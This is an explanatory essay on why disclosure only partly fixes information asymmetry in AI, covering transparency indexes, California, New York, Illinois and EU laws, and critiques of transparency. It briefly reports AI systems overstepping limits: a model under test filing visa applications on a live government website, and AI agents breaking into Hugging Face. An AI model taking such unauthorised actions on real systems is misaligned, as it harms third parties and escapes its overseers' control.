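# Limits of disclosure as a remedy for information asymmetry in AI

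## Why disclosure is proposed as the remedy

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows how it runs, while the buyer mostly has to guess. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have the same advantage over nearly everyone else. A developer knows what data went into a model, which dangerous abilities its testers found, how often its safeguards fail, and how its own staff use the model before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

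Users see only the finished product, so they can judge whether an answer looks right but have almost no way to judge the model that produced it. People subject to automated decisions often see even less. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) describe a CV-screening program that Amazon built and then found, through testing, to systematically disadvantage women. Outsiders learned of this when Reuters reported it in 2018. Regulators have more power than users but can know just as little about what happens inside a company. In May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to use failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic itself reported the episode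 to the government.

The usual remedy is disclosure, which means giving information to an outsider, whether the public, a regulator or an auditor. Disclosure is meant to serve transparency, the wider ideal that a system or organisation should be open to view. It appeals to lawmakers because they can require a company to describe its safety testing without first deciding what good safety testing is. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly made an early case for starting with disclosure in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023). John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also favours starting with mandated transparency, arguing that AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. An older and more ambitious argument from economics holds that disclosure can repair a market damaged by ignorance, and that under the right conditions sellers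 will disclose without any law requiring it.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes the damage that information asymmetry can do to a market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called it probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. Suppose that the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers would value it at one and a half times as much. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons" in American slang), so all cars sell at a single price, *p*. Only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is at most *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth at most 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than *p* at any price. Nobody buys, and trades that would have benefited both sides do not take place.

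In AI, the worry is that if customers cannot tell which developers test for safety, a developer that spends months on testing can charge no more than one that skips it. The analogy with cars is imperfect because a bad car harms its buyer, whereas a dangerous model may harm people who were never its customers. Even perfectly informed customers might therefore pay too little for safety.

### Unraveling and its conditions

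Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that keep such markets from collapsing. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached the more hopeful conclusion that if sellers can prove how good their product is, every seller but the worst will do so voluntarily, because buyers will treat silence as evidence of low quality. Economists call this result unraveling.

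Suppose three developers have models with safety scores of 9, 6 and 3. Buyers know the three scores but not which developer has which, so they treat each model as a 6, the average. The developer at 9 is undervalued, so it publishes its results. Buyers then treat the two remaining models as 4.5, the new average, so the developer at 6 publishes too. Buyers can now infer that the last developer's model is the 3, whether or not it publishes. The same reasoning applies to any group of silent sellers of differing quality, because the best of them is better than the group's average and so has a reason to disclose.

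The conditions are strict, and the same three developers show what happens when each one fails.

Buyers must be able to verify claims. If nobody can check, the developer at 3 will announce a 9, and buyers who expect this will ignore all such announcements and go back to assuming a 6.

For the unraveling to be complete, disclosure must also cost the developer little. If publishing costs the equivalent of 2 points, the developer at 9 still publishes, because it nets 7 rather than the 6 it would get by keeping quiet. The developer at 6 keeps quiet, because it would net only 4 by publishing and gets 4.5 by staying silent. The unraveling then stops, and the worst developer can't be told apart from the middling one. Paperwork is the smallest of the costs that can have this effect. Disclosure may also reveal a method to a competitor or give evidence to a plaintiff.

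Finally, disclosure works only if its audience notices it, understands it and can act on it. The audience must also notice when a developer discloses nothing. If buyers treat every silent developer as a 6, the developer at 6 gains nothing by disclosing, and the developer at 3 enjoys a reputation it has not earned. Readers also need to know what a score measures before they can use it. Even readers who understand the score will not change the developer's incentives if they can neither switch to another product nor order a change. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should ask whom they are publishing for, and which decisions the information might inform, before they publish more of it.

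Critics of disclosure each deny at least one of these conditions. The media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that seeing a system is enough to understand it. Others argue that hardly anyone reads the disclosed documents, that some information is too dangerous to publish, or that regulators lack the means to check or act on what they receive.

### What developers disclose of their own accord

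If the AI market had unraveled, nearly every developer would by now disclose nearly everything its customers care about. The best available measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton compile. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT. The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about each company, such as whether it discloses the size of its training data, or the results of risk tests when it releases a model. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues), came out in December 2025.

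| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that wrote their own report | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored the 95. The image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each.

The fall in scores since 2024 looks worse than it was. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, tightened others and left only nine unchanged. They also compiled reports for six companies that declined to write their own, and those reports scored about half as well as the ones companies wrote. The earlier rise also looks larger than it was, because much of it came from the researchers asking companies directly for information they had never published. Still, there was a real decline. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years went down, and some stopped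 disclosing information they had previously shared. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, stopped disclosing how much computation and energy its training runs used. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report.

Companies disclose more about what their models can do than about the risks. Twelve of the thirteen companies disclosed tests of their models' capabilities, while four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model, and three published any measure of how well their safeguards work. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which readers need to know to tell whether a model can solve the questions or has memorized the answers. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that good test results sell the product, while published risks invite lawsuits.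 Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could expose trade secrets and help bad actors reverse-engineer its models. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary.

All of these violate the condition that disclosure place little burden on the company, and some of the burdens are surely real. But an outsider cannot easily tell a real burden from an excuse. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a company pleading trade secrecy may be protecting an innovation or hiding a bad decision, so the company should not choose what to disclose. The company knows why it is withholding information and outsiders don't, and voluntary disclosure has no obvious way to correct this second information asymmetry.

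One pattern in the Index does look like unraveling. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, more than double the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them and has staff who can understand the answers. Sellers seem to disclose more to buyers who can use the information. The evidence is thin, since it rests on four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes the spread in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to care about transparency, and not to incentives across the industry. These two explanations are hard to separate with only thirteen companies.

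The Index counts disclosures and does not grade safety, so a low score does not mean a company is the 3 in the example. But it does show that silence carries little penalty, since customers have evidently not treated it as a sign of poor safety. OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied at most 3 of the 34 questions about the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. Yet in the same paper, Wan and colleagues describe OpenAI as the world's most valuable private company and Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history.

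### What the law requires

California's legislature reached much the same conclusion about voluntary reporting in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on September 29, 2025. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature said that the major developers already follow the good practice of publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models. It added that not all of them report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient".

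SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, how the developer uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models internally.

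When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Most large developers already publish a system card with each model, describing its testing, abilities and risks. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the law.

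Developers give other information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The threshold is high, and two of the four kinds of incident listed in the statute require a death or injury. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

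Under SB 53, disclosure no longer depends on a developer finding it worthwhile, which is one of the conditions for unraveling. The law also helps somewhat with verification by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But banning false statements is weaker than checking them. The published documents are still the developer's own account of itself, and the law lets the developer redact certain matters.

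New York and Illinois have followed closely. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), and creates a state office to oversee them. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, addresses the verification problem directly by requiring an independent third party to audit large developers' safety practices. No other American jurisdiction required such audits at the time, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. These statutes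 have no federal equivalent, though in October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process.

The European Union's AI Act emphasizes documentation more than publication. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, and to give companies that build on their models the information they need. Wan and colleagues observe that the Act requires little disclosure to the public, and that the code of practice which spells out its duties merely encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. The main exception is that every such developer must publish a summary of its training data. Voluntary disclosure has been weakest in this area, with eight of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index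 satisfying none of its five questions about the size, make-up and accessibility of the data.

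## Ananny and Crawford's argument that seeing a system is not knowing it

The belief that publicity corrects wrongdoing is much older than AI. Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939, compared publicity to sunlight, the best disinfectant. In 2011 the British government expected that publishing official data would create "armchair auditors" who would hold public authorities to account. Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, place recent calls to open up algorithms in the same tradition.

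Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing*, published online in December 2016 and in print in March 2018, attacks the reasoning behind this belief. The reasoning is that observing a system gives insight, insight gives knowledge of how the system works, and knowledge gives the power to govern it.

Suppose Amazon had published its CV-screening program and a rejected applicant had opened the file. Observing the program would give her insight if she could identify what lowered her score. She would turn that insight into knowledge if she could work out that the program marks women down, and why. That knowledge would give her power if she could then make Amazon fix the program or stop using it. She could succeed at any of these steps and still fail at the next.

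Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency. Four concern the audience and its power, three concern what an organisation shows, and three concern the system itself.

### The audience and its power

People who see wrongdoing may be unable to stop it. Exposure works by shaming organisations, and some don't respond to shame. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Critics have exposed the trade repeatedly, yet a person who learns what a broker holds about her can seldom get it removed. Disclosure without a remedy can even make people give up. Bates and colleagues cite the researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who argue that companies' existing disclosures encourage "digital resignation", a feeling that objecting is futile.

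Transparency also leaves oversight to individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it, compare it with what other companies publish, and find other people to debate its meaning with. Ananny and Crawford regard the tireless, well-informed person this requires as a fiction borrowed from market theory. Unraveling depends on buyers of this kind, who notice whenever a company withholds information. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) points out that the burden is heaviest for users without technical training, and warns that information they cannot use may give them a false sense of control.

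Many organisations disclose information to gain trust, but Ananny and Crawford found little conclusive evidence that disclosure builds it. Different audiences trust for different reasons, and people an institution has treated badly may need more than documents before they trust it.

The last limit in this group concerns experts, whose standing depends on knowing what others do not. Members of a profession can let outsiders see their work and still insist that only members are competent to judge it.

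### What an organisation shows

Openness can hurt people. Groups with reason to fear the authorities may need places to talk and plan unobserved, and staff who expect every remark to become public stop speaking frankly. In AI, the same limit on openness applies to information that would help someone cause serious harm.

An organisation can also obscure important information by disclosing too much. Ananny and Crawford draw on *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016), which distinguishes visibility from transparency. Information is visible when someone has recorded and stored it, its owner has approved its release, and outsiders can access it. *Managing Opacity* argues that greater visibility can reduce transparency, because readers have limited time and attention, and it describes two ways this happens. Inadvertent opacity arises when the quantity of material buries the important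 part without anyone intending it. Strategic opacity arises when an organisation deliberately responds to a disclosure requirement by releasing so much that readers tire before they reach what it would like to conceal.

Information can be hard to find because of how it is organised, as well as how much of it there is. According to Stohl and colleagues, one catalogue at the London School of Economics library in the early 1970s listed books in the order they arrived. It included every title, but finding a particular book could mean reading the whole list.

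Inadvertent and strategic opacity look much the same from outside, because both involve just as many documents and only the organisation knows its intentions. A regulator who wanted to punish strategic opacity would have to prove intent. It would be easier to require organisations to make important information easy to find, which would address both kinds. Stohl and colleagues illustrate their theory with examples but provide no measurements, so their article doesn't establish how common either kind is.

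The last limit in this group is a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness. Most workable arrangements lie between the two. California's SB 53, for instance, combines published documents with reports that only the state receives.

### The system itself

Ananny and Crawford take their title from the limit that seeing is not understanding. They draw on educational theorists who argue that people learn how a complicated thing behaves by acting on it and watching the result, and learn much less by looking at its parts. Amazon's staff could read every line of the CV-screening program, but they discovered its bias by testing it.

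Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* describes Heartbleed, a flaw that entered OpenSSL, the security code used by hundreds of thousands of web servers, in 2011. Anyone could read the code, thousands of excellent computer scientists worked with it, and many businesses had a financial interest in its being sound, yet nobody noticed the flaw for two and a half years. The case is weaker evidence against openness than it first appears, because the people who eventually found Heartbleed worked outside the OpenSSL project, and secret code would have made their job harder.

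Even the people who build a system sometimes don't fully understand it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, quote a developer of Pensim2, a pensions model used by the British government. The developer knew how to apply the model's parameters but had "no idea how those parameters were developed". Pensim2 was a conventional statistical model, built up over years by many people. If its developers knew only parts of it, an outsider with the same files would probably know less.

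Finally, a disclosure describes a system at one moment, but systems change. One that learns from new data may behave differently by the time anyone reads the description. The timing of a disclosure also affects what people can do with it. Ananny and Crawford point to the US National Environmental Policy Act, which involves the public at the start of projects that may affect the environment, when objections can still change the plan. Developers of data systems usually explain them after finishing the design.

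### Looking across instead of inside

Ananny and Crawford propose that anyone who wants to hold a system to account should look across it instead of inside it. They define a system as the people, institutions and code that produce a decision together. Looking inside Amazon's program means reading its code, while looking across it means asking who chose the old CVs it learned from, what recruiters did with its scores, which managers could drop it, and what employment law required of them. Some of these questions have answers even if nobody can explain the code.

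Ananny and Crawford treat the limits of transparency as "openings", and in that spirit each one becomes a question about accountability.

| Limit | Question about accountability |
|---|---|
| Disconnection from power | Who can make the organisation change? |
| Burden on individuals | Who reads on behalf of people without the time or training? |
| Trust that does not follow | Whose trust does the organisation want, and what would justify it? |
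| Experts guarding their expertise | Who decides which outsiders are fit to judge? |
| Harm | Whom could publication hurt? |
| Deliberate concealment | Can readers find the part that matters? |
| False choice between secrecy and openness | Who should receive which information? |
| Seeing without understanding | Can outsiders test the system as well as look at it? |
| Opacity to its builders | Should anyone rely on a system that its makers cannot explain? |
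| Change over time | When should disclosure happen, and how often? |

A drawback of this approach is that the more people and institutions a system includes, the easier it is for each to blame another. A published document at least has an owner who can be held responsible for its errors.

### How much the argument proves

*Seeing without knowing* is a work of interpretation and reports no new data. It can establish that every step in the chain may fail, but not how often. This limitation matters a good deal for the claims about trust and power, where the answer surely varies from case to case, but hardly at all for the claim that reading code differs from understanding it, which needs no survey.

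Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing inside a system can help, even if it is not enough. The rejected applicant who cannot change Amazon's program still has something to show a lawyer. Defenders of disclosure concede most of the criticism. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), for example, cites Ananny and Crawford and calls transparency "far from sufficient on its own", because organisations often keep their bad practices until the public or the government presses them.

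Whether disclosure attracts that pressure or replaces it remains in dispute. Disclosure is a good first step if journalists and legislators act on what companies publish, even when most people ignore it. But it may delay stronger rules if it satisfies everyone that something has been done. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, a prominent advocate of opening "black boxes", has moved some way towards the second view. Bates and colleagues recount that he and Benedetta Brevini have since asked whether demanding transparency instead of a ban implies that using algorithms for something like criminal sentencing is acceptable.

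Another weakness is that "seeing inside" can mean several different things. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of what an algorithm does as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code does it, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion. An applicant contesting her rejection needs run transparency, while a regulator looking for bias needs functional transparency. Publishing the code gives neither of them quite what they need. Some of the failures that Ananny and Crawford blame on transparency may therefore be failures to disclose the right thing, which better rules could correct.

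The most practical complaint is that Ananny and Crawford offer questions as their alternative without specifying which institution should answer them. Kemper and Kolkman come closer to an answer, arguing that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning informed people willing to examine it and object. Their evidence comes from eight cases of organisations using algorithmic models, which they studied over two and a half years through interviews, observation and documents.

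One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that people became less inclined to dispute the results once the model was open. If they were right, openness produced trust without the scrutiny that would have justified it. This is the impression of a few developers and not a controlled comparison, but it makes the trust limit look more complicated than Ananny and Crawford's version, because disclosure may produce trust too readily as well as fail to produce it.

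Expertise alone does not make an audience critical either. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed Pensim2, was well qualified because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman thought this also made it unlikely to question whether that type of model was the right one. A critical audience has to understand the work and be independent enough to doubt it, but people who understand it have often learned by doing similar work. Kemper and Kolkman do not explain who would recruit or pay such an audience.

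Bates and colleagues ran into resource problems when they tried to write accessible accounts of data systems at Britain's welfare department, the BBC and the National Health Service. They propose measures that a legislature could enact, including stronger legal rights to information, shared decisions about what to make transparent, and proper funding for the work.

### A model that changes after release

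Ananny and Crawford wrote before the current generation of AI, so their three limits concerning the system itself need checking against a recent model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model for routine business work, on September 22, 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Fifteen days later it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), a new safety document for an October update to Sol and the cheaper Luna.

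The limit concerning change clearly applies, since anyone who began a careful study of the September model had about two weeks before OpenAI updated it. But OpenAI published a new document with the update. Change over time defeats a disclosure made once, but it is a much weaker objection to one that the developer repeats, although each repetition gives readers more to read. The product around a model also changes. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT gained the ability to start a task when an email arrives and to work on some websites where the user has logged in. Changes like these could increase the damage a model's mistake does even if its answers stay the same, which is a good reason to look across the system.

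The problem of seeing without understanding also remains. The October document covers topics such as false statements, deception of users, and resistance to attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Test results on these topics can show how often a model misbehaves under test, but not why, or how it will behave in situations nobody tested. People outside OpenAI can, however, question the model themselves and watch what it does. Ananny and Crawford recommend this kind of learning, which was not open to the applicants whom Amazon's program scored.

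AI systems are still partly opaque to their builders, though less so than in 2016. Developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model has learned. By mid-2024 they could pick out recognisable features, roughly the concepts a model uses, in models with billions of adjustable numbers. They can also trace some of the "circuits" through which features combine to produce an answer, and change a model's behaviour by intervening on them. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, that current methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation and are hard to scale to frontier models.

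Many of these researchers study a simpler stand-in for the model, which they train to reproduce the model's internal activity. The stand-in may compute the same output in a different way, so if researchers search it for a circuit that produces deception and find none, the real model may still have one.

Barez and colleagues also question whether knowing how a system works gives people control over it. Many researchers in the field assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but the survey describes this assumption as largely untested.

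## Disclosures that go unread or do not inform

An honest, complete disclosure may still be unusable because it is too long, too technical, or one of too many. A company may also publish a disclosure that satisfies the rule but leaves readers no better informed, a practice known as compliance theater. Shorter, clearer documents can help overwhelmed readers, but they do not address the problem of companies that prefer to be vague.

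### Overload and accumulation

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, made the best-known attack on mandatory disclosure. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of their book of the same name, distinguishes overload, in which one disclosure holds more than its reader can absorb, from accumulation, in which so many disclosures compete for attention that none gets enough.

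Mortgages show the difference between overload and accumulation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau experimented with simpler templates and produced a form that did well in laboratory tests. But that form is only one of at least 50 that a borrower receives when signing for a mortgage, which together easily exceed a hundred pages. Other laws require the rest, and no single agency can reduce the pile. Simplifying one form therefore reduces overload but not accumulation. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture, because each new mandate uses some of it and no one counts how much that takes from the others.

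AI disclosures have also begun to accumulate. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, gathered the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 documents in all. Some were files that a company had replaced without changing the version label. There are also system cards, training-data summaries and incident reports.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is narrower than their book's subtitle, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, suggests. In *Response to Disclosurites* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), they say they object to rules that require one party to a transaction to inform the other so that it can decide well. They do not object to reports that a government collects to regulate, such as emissions data. Their argument therefore applies to what developers publish under SB 53, but hardly at all to the incident reports developers send to the state.

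### Mandates that worked

Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly ask whether readers make better decisions. Their critics reply that disclosure can also change the company that discloses, even if its customers do nothing. The economist Ginger Jin gives several examples in The Regulatory Review, an online journal. When American water utilities had to disclose contaminant levels, large utilities cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent, although customers could hardly switch to other water. Dialysis clinics that received poor public ratings later had lower death rates. The ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers, so managers apparently acted because they disliked looking bad.

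Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, calls a disclosure dynamic if it is meant to make sellers improve their products, and static if it is meant to help buyers choose among existing products. Craswell agrees with roughly 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but objects that they never define success, since every disclosure fails if the standard is high enough.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer that the successes are few and modest. For example, people who see calorie counts on a menu order slightly less but then eat more between meals. Some of the supposed successes are also disclosures they never criticized, such as the tax returns and passports cited in another defence of disclosure in The Regulatory Review. They would repeal every useless mandate, partly because each one adds to the number of disclosures people face.

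Ben-Shahar and Schneider did not choose their examples of failure at random, and Jin picked successes to make a point, so nobody can say what share of mandates work. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, recommends testing which disclosures work, without a presumption either way. That seems right, but it gives limited support to defenders of AI disclosure. The water utilities and dialysis clinics had to publish figures that anyone could compare, whereas a safety framework contains no such figures and each developer chooses its own thresholds.

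Jin's evidence is more damaging to the idea that companies will disclose voluntarily. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, began letting restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene inspection grades. Only 57.6 percent of inspections led to a posted grade, and 48 percent of the restaurants that did not post had an A, although unraveling predicts that every restaurant with an A would post it. The grades were already verified, and posting one cannot have cost much. Full inspection reports were already online, which may have made posting seem unnecessary, but diners evidently did not penalize restaurants much for leaving their grades off display.

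### Whether intermediaries need mandates

Intermediaries could read the disclosures that ordinary people won't. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that this justifies mandatory disclosure, because they think intermediaries can do their work without it. That is plausible for toasters, which a consumer magazine can buy and test. It is partly true of AI, since anyone can query a released model, and Reuters reported on Amazon's CV-screening program even though no law had required Amazon to disclose it.

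But questioning a model reveals only how it behaves. Shen, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that it cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a company accurately reported what it paid the workers who labelled it. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally. An intermediary who wants such facts needs a leak, a cooperative company or a mandate. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim is therefore weakest for the information that developers have most reason to withhold.

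### An experiment with short, honest disclosures

Arguments about overload assume that people could use a disclosure if it were brief and clear. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested this with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a fixed sum for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could keep using a good one.

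The researchers varied the number of bad systems and the amount of disclosure. Three groups of 50 people faced three, six or nine bad systems and saw only the systems' names. Three more groups of 50 faced the same mixtures but also saw each system's accuracy score. The score was an imperfect guide because a third of the bad systems scored as well as the good ones. A final group of 30 faced nine bad systems and saw both the accuracy scores and a rating of data quality, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

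The design determined how much the accuracy score helped. When six systems were bad, four of them had low scores, so someone who avoided low scores was choosing among four good systems and two bad ones. That person had a 65% chance of getting a correct answer (4/6 × 90% + 2/6 × 15%).

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right |
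|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

Erlei and colleagues conclude that disclosing accuracy alone was enough to offset a doubling of the bad systems, from three to six. When six systems are bad, a high-scoring one is nearly as good a choice as a randomly chosen one is when three are bad, and people got most of the benefit of choosing by score. People who saw the scores did not delegate more often, but they delegated to better systems. They gained about 1.2 extra correct answers in every ten decisions with three bad systems, and 0.8 with six. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55% of the time, so people facing nine bad systems would have done better to answer for themselves than to delegate even to a high-scoring system, yet many continued to delegate.

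The group with full disclosure almost always avoided the bad systems when they delegated, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Answering the rest themselves cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of thirty.

Overload is a poor explanation, because these people had only two ratings per system to read and clearly understood them. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as a possibility, but self-reported willingness to take risks did not predict how much people delegated. The payments are also evidence against it. Each decision paid a fixed sum or nothing, so people should prefer a 90% chance of the money to a 55% chance whatever their attitude to risk. They may have overrated their own judgment, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted the ratings. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also tested full disclosure on only 30 people,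 in a market where nine out of ten systems were bad, which might have made them wary.

The results for accuracy scores are still evidence that disclosure can work, because people used a short disclosure that bore directly on their choice. However, the researchers controlled the scores and made sure they were true, which no developer can do when writing about its own model.

### Compliance theater in California's training-data law

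AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues use the law to illustrate three gaps between the aims of disclosure laws and their results.

The specification gap lies between a law's aim and the information it requires. One aim of training-data disclosure is to protect people whose personal information or creative work a developer has used. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs to be able to submit it and receive a yes or no. AB 2013 requires only "a high-level summary". Lawmakers weakened the wording from "a description" in an earlier draft after industry objected. Google says in its summary that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which doesn't tell the novelist whether her book was used. OpenAI describes its sources in broad categories,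 such as publicly available data and data from partners. Anthropic gives more detail and tries to cover every item in the law, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three summaries is specific enough to guarantee protection for personal data or copyright.

A disclosure law can impose a duty without giving developers much reason to obey it. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and does not provide for audits. The state's attorney general could probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, for up to $2,500 per violation. By contrast, breaches of the EU AI Act's transparency rules can bring fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Full disclosure can also help copyright plaintiffs, so a vague disclosure can carry less financial risk. Outsiders would struggle to expose a false summary of training data, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing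 it.

One developer, xAI, sued to block the law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and compels speech. xAI also complained that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues make a similar point.

Campaigners often ask for "nutrition labels" for AI, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well food labels work. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. These figures are old, but food labels are easier to check than AI labels would be, because a laboratory can buy a box of cereal and measure its vitamins, while outsiders cannot measure a developer's training data.

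The impact gap is that even accurate disclosures may change nothing. If every capable model learned from as much of the internet as its developer could collect, a customer who objects has no alternative. The case of the water utilities suggests that disclosure can still work in that situation, since their customers had no alternative either. But the utilities had to publish figures that could embarrass them, and a developer is unlikely to be embarrassed by stating that its data "may include" copyrighted work.

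Companies can also respond to a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to face a penalty for reporting too much than too little. The more products list sesame, the less useful the label is to someone with an allergy. An AI developer can protect itself in much the same way by writing "may include" in a disclosure.

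### Promises that change

SB 53 is more demanding than AB 2013, but critics say it is similarly uninformative. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the law against ten principles and finds only partial or vague alignment with most of them. It concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", with no independent audit of whether a developer does what it intends. This is somewhat unfair, because the law also requires developers to follow their frameworks and to report results and incidents. But it describes the frameworks themselves reasonably well, and readers can hold a developer to its intentions only if they know when those intentions change.

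Zhu measured how often developers tell readers about such changes, tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then read the developer's account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. A change counts as announced if the account describes what changed and in which direction, and as partially announced if the account names the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance. A change is silent if the account doesn't identify it at all.

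The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Its strict form counts partially announced changes as failures, and its lenient form does not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

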